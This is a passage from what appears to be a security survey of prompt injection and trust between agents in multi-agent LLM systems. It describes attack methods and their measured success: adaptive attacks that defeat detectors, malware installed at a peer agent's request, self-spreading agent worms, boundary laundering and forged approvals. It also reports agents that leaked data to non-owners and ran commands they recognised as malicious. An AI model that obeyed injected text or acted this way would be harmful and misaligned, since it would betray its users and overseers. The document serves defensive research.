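Newer models do better, though much depends on where the injected text appears. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts gave the attacker a 78.6% chance of success, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect attacks succeeded 2.9–3.8% of the time against the three versions of GPT-5.6. The indirect rate matters more for a multi-LLM system because its agents mostly read documents and one another's output.

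Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But companies are hard to rank on such figures because they report different results. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

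After 6,000 attempts failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) still advised against deployments where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The statistics support his advice, because with no successes in 6,000 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who sent 2,000 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

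### Filters and guard models under adaptive attack

A company can also put a filter or guard model in front of its agents. Developers usually test these defenses on a fixed set of known attacks, and many defenses stop nearly all of the attacks. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and revise it, so an adaptive test also revises failed attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that add wording to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested, which classify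 text as safe or unsafe, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the automated search had ample computing power and access to each detector's confidence scores, which an outsider usually lacks. The results show that a determined attacker can defeat these detectors, but not how often an ordinary criminal would. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited defence against unsophisticated attacks.

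Work from 2026 mostly agrees, though with smaller numbers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the highest average attack success rate against defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Case selection may explain some of that gap, since the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks covered only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

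*MINE* (November 2026) describes a filter that did better. It removes suspicious passages from a document and keeps the rest. An attacker with full knowledge of the method succeeded 4.76% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 23.20% on another. However, the filter's developers designed the attack, and it followed a fixed plan, while Nasr and colleagues' search kept revising its attempts, so other researchers may find a stronger attack.

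In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a perimeter defence, so a perimeter can hold when the check is exact. A program can easily recognise a secret it already knows, but it would have more trouble with the false bank account in the invoice example, which looks like any other account.

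An attack that gets past a filter may still fail. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) followed malicious emails through each stage of an email agent's work. The defences detected 49.66% of the submissions, and another 46.80% escaped detection but led to no tool call. Only 0.72% of submissions, or roughly 1.5% of those that escaped detection, achieved the attacker's full aim. Counting every missed email as a breach would greatly exaggerate the danger, although a fraudster may need only a few successes.

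The same paper shows that detectors trained on past attacks can perform much worse on later ones. It trained classifiers to predict which emails would get through and measured them with an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions. The score was 0.82 when the training and test emails came from the same mixture, but 0.46 when the classifier was trained on the first phase of attacks and tested on the second.

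The competition's data also suggest that two models may not be independent checks. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A weak guard model in front of a strong working model may therefore add little protection against attacks good enough to beat the strong one. But screening text is a different task from acting on it, so fewer attacks might beat both models in practice.

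### When another agent makes the request

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens inside the boundary by trying to make agents install malware on their own computers. Each agent had access to a Linux terminal, and an attack counted as successful if the malware connected to the attacker's machine.

The malicious instruction reached the agents in three ways. In direct injection, it was part of the agent's input. In poisoned retrieval, it was hidden in a document that the agent looked up while answering an innocent user's question. The peer-agent attack used two agents. The first read the poisoned document but had no terminal, so it asked the second, which had one, to run the command.

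The figures rose between an earlier version of the paper and the newest one:

| Route | Earlier version: models that failed, of 17 | Newest version: models that failed, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Poisoned retrieval | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Request from a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The most likely reason is tougher testing. The earlier version describes a single malicious command. The newest version tests each model with six prompts, up to three times per prompt, and counts the model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds. The list of models changed only slightly.

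These percentages are shares of models, so they can't be compared directly with the competition's rates per attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that fails on 8.5% of them has an 80% chance of failing at least once in 18 attempts, and a model that fails on 0.5% has a 9% chance. The peer-agent result doesn't depend on repeated attempts, because a single prompt worked against all 18 models. The most effective prompt for poisoned retrieval worked against 14.

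Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The evidence comes from three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the poisoned document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct attack, but all three ran the command when another agent asked. The other 15 models failed every test, so their results don't show whether they trust other agents more.

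A simpler explanation is that the second agent complied because its only job was to carry out instructions from other agents. The system prompts asked for little more than efficient and secure work, because the researchers wanted to measure the models' own caution. The 100% result is therefore good evidence against connecting an obedient agent to an unrestricted terminal, but weaker evidence that language models have a general bias towards other AI systems.

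A smaller follow-up supports this reading. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for a basic network test and repeated the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked on all three, because the agents passed the malicious part along to the tool. The peer-agent attack failed on all three, because the second agent took only the network address it needed from the request and ignored the rest. That attack worked again when the researchers substituted a more versatile tool that could start other programs. The tool's abilities mattered more than the source of the request, which favours least privilege. Developers therefore also have to check what a tool can do, since one with a narrow purpose may have much broader abilities.

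Every model compromised by poisoned retrieval or by a peer's request still gave the user a correct answer, so a company that reviewed only the final answers would have missed these attacks. In the direct attack, five models recognised that the command was malicious and ran it anyway.

Agents can be just as careless about who is asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), live agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners. One researcher invented an urgent problem and received a file of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him. The agents refused requests that sounded suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. They judged requests by how harmful they appeared, though checking whether the person had any right to make them would have been more useful.

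Names can also mislead orchestrators. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how a sub-agent's displayed brand affects the authority an orchestrator gives it. In one case, the researchers tell one of two sub-agents to disregard a risk. GPT-5.6 Luna then consults both, one labelled as its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as Kimi K3. Such a label doesn't show whether the advice is safe, so an orchestrator that gives it weight is treating a name as a credential.

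### What agents disclose as trust rises

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied leaks between agents meant to cooperate. One agent held confidential information, and another asked it for help with a task. They recorded 1,488 of these exchanges, which they call interaction chains, in 19 scenarios set in companies, deep-sea archaeology and a colony on Mars.

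The experiments used three levels of trust, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The scenario texts set these levels in words, so the numbers are not precise settings. A manager agent might be told that it did not trust an employee at all, or that it trusted the employee very much. The agents had no tools, network access or memory of earlier exchanges.

The main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of exchanges in which the final output went beyond the minimum necessary information:

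over-exposure rate = exchanges that disclosed too much ÷ all exchanges.

The average rates were as follows. AgentScope, LangGraph and AutoGen are the software frameworks that ran the conversations.

| Model and framework | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
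| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

In every row, leaks became more common as trust rose. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek leaked about three times as often in the AutoGen framework as in AgentScope. Telling an agent to distrust another agent still left leak rates of 5–38%, so it is a poor substitute for an access rule.

Some of the recorded leaks may have been reasonable. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold catches fire, and the manager can't move the gold alone. An employee who wants to help asks for the entry code, which the manager must keep secret. GPT never gave the code to a distrusted employee but always gave it at the two higher trust levels. Many people would do the same, but under the study's strict measure, any disclosure of the code is excessive.

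Xu and colleagues argue that trust creates a trade-off because it also helps agents complete their tasks, but their evidence for this benefit is weak. The task-success figures they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its leak rates, so they don't measure usefulness separately. The sample is also small. With 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six combinations of model and framework, there were at most about four exchanges per combination on average, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single entry.

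The researchers also tried two defences: dividing the secret among several agents, so that none of them could reveal all of it, and adding a guardian agent to check replies. At the highest trust level, these reduced Llama-3-8B's leak rate from 71% to 38% and 36% respectively, and DeepSeek's from 50% to 39% and 40%. The reductions are useful, but a leak rate of more than one in three is still too high for a warehouse code. The models had the secrets in their prompts from the start. A policy engine could avoid this problem by opening the warehouse for an authorised employee without giving the code to a model.

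### How an attack spreads

A leak involves only two agents, but some attacks, first demonstrated in 2024, copy themselves from one agent to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II, a 2024 study, with showing that a self-replicating prompt could pass through several AI applications. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, showed that such a prompt could also spread through messages between connected agents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Agent Smith, a study by Gu and others in which an attack spread through images and the agents' memories.

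A simple model borrowed from epidemiology helps to explain the later results. If each compromised agent passes the attack to k others, and it takes hold in a fraction s of them, then each compromised agent produces on average

R = k × s

new ones. The attack grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. With s = 0.5, an agent that contacts one other has R = 0.5, while an agent that contacts four has R = 2. A defender can reduce k by limiting which agents may communicate, or reduce s by making each agent harder to compromise. In a straight pipeline k is 1, so the chance that the attack survives h steps is s multiplied by itself h times.

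*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-propagating attack with five models in 2,250 trials. The agents ran on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an existing agent framework. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack succeeded in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those where it arrived in a malicious add-on. Once it had entered an agent's startup file, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. In tests of its spread, which stopped at five steps, the attack travelled more than four steps on average when agents passed on a link or an add-on. When they had to reproduce it in their own words, it gradually lost its meaning and travelled three steps on average.

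*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar difference with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The attack spread through agents' memories and the files they shared, and it was stronger when an outside service restored the original text at every step. Without that service, it weakened whenever an agent failed to copy it. But in 12 of the 23 runs where it spread unaided, it stopped only because there were no more agents to infect. A conventional firewall that blocks unapproved outgoing connections might cut off the outside service, so the perimeter is still useful.

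An attack can contaminate later agents in a pipeline more often than the agent where it enters. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) introduced false content only at the Planner, the first of four agents, and found contaminated output from the Planner in 40% of runs, the Executor in 47%, the Specialist in 72% and the Validator in 75%. The rate was highest at the Validator, although its name suggests that it should catch errors. The figures imply that in at least 35% of runs the Validator's output was contaminated although the Planner's looked clean. A filter on the Planner's output would have missed those cases, because the content could travel through shared records as well as messages. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

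Ordinary biases behave differently. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how far one agent's preferences as an evaluator carried over to the next. In one run, the three steps transmitted 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191 of the effect, which leaves

0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 ≈ 0.0055,

or about half of one per cent. Nobody had designed these preferences to spread. The contrast suggests that connecting agents isn't enough to make every fault contagious, and that deliberate attacks last longer because they include a reason or a means to pass them on.

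Instructions to be careful have had mixed results. The most specific warning tested against AgentWorm reduced its success rate only from 65% to 37%. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), however, explicit warnings made agents completely immune to ideas that included a call to spread the message. Some agents persuaded an infected one to rewrite its instructions and drop the idea. Idle agents without a defined role were the most susceptible, and agents were less receptive when they believed a message came from social media. The two studies' results may differ because a strange idea with a call to spread it is easier to recognise than an add-on that looks like part of the agent's job.

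### From an undefended interior to zero trust

These experiments give good reason to doubt that agents inside a boundary should trust one another. They are much weaker evidence for zero trust, because most of them didn't test it. Lupinacci and colleagues, for example, gave agents terminal access with no authorisation layer between the request and the machine. A policy enforcement point might have blocked the malware, but so might a sandbox (an isolated environment where programs can do little damage) or withholding terminal access. A fair test would run the same attack on the same system with and without checks between agents, as one experiment with a four-agent pipeline has done.

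The AgentWorm results also show that a filter on an agent's commands could stop the immediate damage while the attack remained in the startup file and continued to spread. The infected agent then became a carrier, harmless until someone gave it wider permissions or the attack used a tool that the filter allowed. A zero-trust system would have the same weakness if it required authorisation for every command but let agents write freely to their own startup files and message any peer.

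These results may also be out of date. All 18 models in the newest version of the malware study date from between November 2024 and July 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the peer-agent test on models from 2026. The closest evidence is mixed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the injected instruction and finished the legitimate task in 77% of 200 indirect attacks, far better than the 2025 models managed against poisoned documents. But in legal work its resistance dropped sharply when the instruction looked like an ordinary step in the workflow, as most messages between agents do.

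Resistance to attacks at the perimeter also may not carry over to attacks from inside. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for security against malicious prompts. But once researchers had compromised one robot in a team, it scored 0.62 for how readily the unsafe influence spread and 0.77 for how readily robots obeyed it. GPT-4o had a lower security score, 91.2, and a higher score for spread, 0.76, so using the model with the higher security score helped somewhat.

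Attacks that build up over several sessions have had less scrutiny. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark that tests them. An example in the invoice system would be a false supplier record that the Reader stores in March and the Planner first uses in June.

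## Controlled tests of checks between agents

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, by Safin, Zisad and colleagues, tests the same attack on a four-agent system with and without checks. A Supervisor passes each task to the other three agents in a fixed order. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator decides whether the task may go ahead, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email headers from the energy company Enron. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, Google's Gemma 4.

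Safin and colleagues used 60 tasks, of which the pipeline should complete the 36 safe ones and refuse the other 24. They ran each attack with three random seeds, which gives 180 trials for each configuration.

The tests covered two attacks. In "memory poisoning", a compromised routine replaces the Validator and writes a forged approval into the agents' shared record. In "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely claims the task has already been approved. The real Validator then reads the Researcher's summary and decides whether to approve the task.

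The defence is at the Executor, which requires a signed token valid for one task and one use, then checks whether a separate policy allows the requested action on that resource. The policy check doesn't use the retrieved documents, so their wording can't influence it.

### A compromised reviewer and a blocked action

Safin and colleagues measured the final harm and the state of the reviewer separately. The unsafe action rate is

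UAR = FN ÷ (TP + FN),

where FN is the number of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out and TP the number that the pipeline blocked. The judgment bypass rate is

JBR = N_b ÷ N_a,

where N_a is the number of unsafe tasks under attack and N_b the number of those in which the attack skipped or overrode the Validator's review. The results were:

| Attack | Checks at the Executor | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | False blocks |
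|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Under memory poisoning, the checks stopped every unsafe action, but the Validator stayed compromised. An operator who counted only harmful actions would find none and might not notice that the Validator had stopped reviewing.

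Safin and colleagues then tested the token and the policy separately, using one seed and an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone stopped none of the unsafe tasks, while the policy alone stopped all of them. Anyone with the key can sign an approval, and a valid signature shows where the approval came from but not whether the action is permitted. Tokens should still prevent an attacker without the key from forging or reusing an approval, but the experiment did not test this.

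Unexpectedly, the hijacking attack led the Validator to refuse about half of the legitimate tasks that came with a forged approval, because it treated the approvals as suspicious. The Executor's checks can't explain the fall from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they only act on tasks that the Validator has approved. The two confidence intervals also overlap. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company's work could therefore do so by putting fake approvals in its documents.

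To deal with this, the researchers added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, instructed to delete claims of prior approval and leave everything else unchanged. False blocks fell from 53 of 108 safe trials (49.1%) to 8 (7.4%). The judgment bypass rate rose from zero to 4.2% (3 of 72 unsafe trials), probably because the Validator now judged the tasks on their merits and sometimes got them wrong. The Executor blocked all three. Since the Observer cannot approve anything, its mistakes cause some inconvenience but do not authorise an action.

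### How much the pipeline experiment proves

The fall from 100% to 0% in the memory-poisoning experiment is less dramatic than it sounds because the compromise was built in. A routine that never calls a model replaced the Validator, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker could take over a real one. The 100% result without defenses shows only that an Executor without checks follows the instructions it receives.

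The main policy also mirrored the labels the researchers used to grade the tasks. Its perfect score therefore shows that the Executor enforces its policy, but not that the policy can recognise unsafe actions. A hand-written allowlist that had no access to the labels also let no unsafe actions through, which is stronger evidence, but the same team wrote both the allowlist and the tasks. Agent hijacking caused no unsafe actions even without the defence, so that test does not show that the defence prevents them. A less obvious forgery might have fooled the Validator.

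A policy of this kind would probably miss the invoice fraud, because it checks only the type of action and the resource, and the Payer is allowed to pay suppliers. To catch the fraud, it would also have to check where the account number came from.

### A planner that never reads the data

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, splits one agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value depends on, and can check a policy before each tool call.

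Suppose a user asks the system to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The privileged model writes three steps: fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to the colleague. An instruction in the notes to forward them to a stranger may spoil the summary, but it can't add a fourth step. This property is called control-flow integrity. Outside data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

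Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and completes a comparable share of tasks. Other reports of its task completion are less positive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a commentary from a security start-up, puts the completion rate at 67%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 legitimate tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it and was comparing it with its own system, so the figure of 29 may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL.

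Much of CaMeL's protection also depends on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it with policy checks off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. Another failure involved a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Control-flow integrity gave little protection here because the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tool ran.

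Real websites have similar weaknesses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the CaMeL design to agents that operate a screen, describes an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. A check of the page's code caught the advertisement in one banner format but missed it in another.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Giving every agent its own CaMeL does not make the whole system safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an Orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

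The Orchestrator and the database agent both followed their original programs, but the Orchestrator put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the Orchestrator as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the injected text and added a step to send the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can use one another's results in new requests, any hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has some request that allows boundary laundering.

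Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner can read, and the other carries data, which it cannot. The interpreter refuses to run an instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
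|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from protecting the agents individually. This result probably understates the value of the second channel, because every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering, and a real attacker could choose that method deliberately. The table also shows that the benchmark is becoming too easy, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of its attacks without added protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, however, that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work.

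On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85, or about one task in seven in total. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before it saw the data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can respond to an unexpected result by trying another tool only if its program allowed for that result.

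Multi-CaMeL works for hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Peer networks and shared memories remain open problems, and the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies. The experiments ran without any policies on data. In the invoice system, multi-CaMeL would keep the fraudster's note away from the Payer's planner, but the false account number could still reach the payment through the data channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that payments directed by a document were a recurring weakness in this family of defences. Stopping such payments requires a rule about the account itself, such as the check against the supplier register.

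### Permissions that follow the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check between an ordinary agent and its tools. Its policies are rules about tools and their arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. The program blocks any call that no rule allows, and it always makes the same decision for the same call under the same rules.

A language model drafts the policy from the user's request, before it has read any outside data. It can propose changes as the work goes on, which is risky because by then it may have read an attacker's text. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

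A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing new. A logic solver checks this. Any expansion needs approval, from a person or from a setting that the operator has chosen. So a fooled model can ask for more authority, but it can't quietly give itself any.

With GPT-4o and no defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark and 70.3% of the time on the ASB benchmark. Progent cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, with little effect on legitimate tasks. Without updates to the first policy, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. These tests approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so they provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. With a careful human reviewer, the AgentDojo rate was zero, and only 6% of updates needed the reviewer's decision.

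Shi and colleagues also tried Progent on a coordinator with six specialised agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously worked. However, they put a single layer of checks around the whole system and did not check messages between the agents, so this setup is a strict perimeter around the tools. That may be enough when all the agents work for one user, but it wouldn't stop one agent from misleading another about a permitted action.

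Later work confirmed that this kind of enforcement is dependable within its limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. The paper's own system performed about as well as Progent, which led by 1.6 percentage points. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moved enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that a fooled model made to functions outside its permissions.

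*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In banking tasks, these checks reduced the measured success rate of attacks on two models from 46.5% and 44.1% to zero. However, some injected payments still went out to the account's known payees, and the benchmark didn't count them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a stricter allowlist, which blocked one genuine first payment to a new payee and so reduced completion of legitimate banking tasks from 100% to 80%. Both models in that small test had already resisted the attack without the allowlist, so on these tasks it lowered task completion with no measured reduction in successful attacks.

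### Why a model can draft a policy but shouldn't decide

Progent's policies, drafted with GPT-4o, worked well. This may seem to conflict with the 27% that GPT-4.1, a newer model, scored on complex permissions in OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark by Sanyal and others. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), OrgAccess consists of synthetic organisational hierarchies and permissions, and even strong models struggle when several rules interact.

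Progent's model has to work out which tools one request needs, whereas a model in OrgAccess has to combine rules that may conflict, such as when a manager may normally read a file but a project restriction forbids it. A person can also correct a drafted policy before it takes effect. Both benchmarks tested models that are now old. Newer ones would probably score higher on OrgAccess, but an attacker's text could still mislead them.

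### The genuine agent that works for someone else

None of these permission checks detects an agent that misuses its legitimate access. Attestation doesn't either, because a prompt injection leaves both the software and the machine unchanged.

*Attestation is All You Need* describes this problem on supercomputers. A scientist with access to three projects starts an agent to analyse data for one of them, and the agent inherits access to all three. An attacker hides an instruction in the header of a telescope image. The agent reads it, opens files from another project, and includes their contents in its encrypted requests to the company that hosts its language model. The agent's login is valid, the file permissions allow the access, and the traffic goes to an approved address.

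The paper proposes "behavioural attestation", which checks what an agent does against a profile of its task. Its system, AEGIS, lists the files, tools, network destinations and amounts of data that a job should need. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed report every second. If the actions don't fit the profile, AEGIS can slow, suspend or shut down the job. It also compares agents, so it can detect when one writes to a shared file and another soon reads it.

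AEGIS detected all four attacks its designers built, in three trials each, after about half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically escaped. Losing that much of a genomics dataset matters little, but a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes. To protect secrets that small, the system would have to block the action before it happened.

In further tests, which used recorded attacks in a controlled environment, AEGIS caught every attack. Removing any one of its four specialised checks let one attack through, and a policy based only on file paths caught none. One of the four checks was a list of known injection patterns, so the perfect score depends partly on recognising an attack by its wording. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

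The main limitation is that an agent that stays within its profile raises no alarm, even if it is following an attacker's instructions. AEGIS would detect the invoice Reader trying to contact the bank, but not a false entry in the invoice record.

### Scoring the messages themselves

A softer approach is to estimate how trustworthy each message is. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, do this with a model's attention weights, which determine how much each piece of text influences the next step. They found that unreliable messages produce distinctive patterns in these weights, and trained six simple classifiers on more than 20,000 labelled examples to recognise factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. A message that scores too badly on any of these does not reach the next agent.

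In tests with four-agent and six-agent systems, the classifiers caught 77–90% of malicious messages. A language model asked directly to rate the messages caught only about half to two-thirds. On one set of physics questions, an attack that altered messages to make the system refuse to work succeeded 94.6% of the time without filtering and 23.5% with it.

The filter also flagged 7–10% of messages when there was no attack. He and colleagues say this reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but some of their results show larger losses. On one set of programming tasks, the error rate rose from 28.7% to 32.8%.

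They also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent with more than 80% of its recent messages flagged. This caught every malicious agent in their tests and removed no honest ones. An attacker could avoid it by misbehaving less often. If half of an agent's messages are malicious, and the filter flags 85% of those and 8% of the rest, the overall rate is

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.08 ≈ 0.47,

which is well below the threshold.

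He and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the filter. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the scoring system, which they consider unrealistic. But they used the openly available model Llama 3.1 and released their code and training data, so an attacker could build a close copy of the system and practise on it. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues are a good reason not to rely on the reported detection rates.

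The six scores also leave out authority. The message "The supplier has changed banks, and finance has approved the new account" is clear, relevant and well written, but checking whether it is true requires the company's own records. Neither the attention weights nor the web search that He and colleagues use for doubtful facts would reveal those. Like Safin and colleagues' Observer, a filter of this kind could remove some bad messages early, as long as the payment still has to pass a check that doesn't depend on the score.

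## Protocol studies: identity, permission tokens and trust in the authority that issues them

If the supplier runs a billing agent, the invoice company's Planner could catch the false bank account by asking that agent whether the supplier's account has changed. But the two agents belong to different companies, so each needs proof of the other's identity and proof that contact is allowed.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which a central service, the Provider, keeps a register of owners and their agents and decides which agents may contact each other. Once the Provider has introduced two agents, they communicate directly.

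### From registration to the first message

Each owner registers first. The owner creates a pair of signing keys and gets a certificate from a certificate authority, an outside body that vouches for who owns a public key. The owner sends the certificate, an email address and a passphrase to the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that a real person is registering. Agents therefore can't register themselves, and investigators can trace each one to a human owner.

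The owner then registers each agent by submitting its name, device, network address and several public keys. One key is for encrypted connections, another is a long-term key for access control, and the rest are one-time keys. The owner signs these details, and the agent keeps the matching private keys. The Provider checks the signatures, confirms that the name and address are unique, and signs the record.

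The owner also sets a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller may collect. The supplier might allow 10 keys to any agent at the invoice company but 15 to the Planner. The most specific rule applies, so the Planner may collect up to 15. If no rule matches a caller, the Provider refuses it.

The Planner can now contact the billing agent:

1. The Planner asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it and the Planner has keys left, the Provider sends the billing agent's address and certificates with a single one-time key, and deducts one from the Planner's allowance.
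2. The Planner checks the supplier's signatures, opens an encrypted connection to the billing agent, and presents the one-time key along with its own signed record.
3. The billing agent checks the record and the key. Both agents then compute the same secret without sending it.
4. The billing agent creates an access token, encrypts it with a key derived from the secret, and sends it to the Planner.
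5. The Planner attaches the token to each request. The billing agent checks that it issued the token to the Planner, that the token has not expired, and that some of its quota of requests remains.

The third step uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In simplified form, let a be the private half of the billing agent's one-time key and b the private half of the Planner's long-term key. The public halves are gᵃ and gᵇ, where g is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The billing agent computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and the Planner computes (gᵃ)ᵇ. Both equal gᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly compute.

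If K is the key they derive from this secret, the token is

token = Encrypt(K; random number, issue time, expiry time, Q, Planner's public access key),

where Q is the quota. Most access tokens carry a signature so that other parties can verify them. SAGA's token doesn't need one because the agent that issues it is also the one that checks it.

### What the protocol protects against

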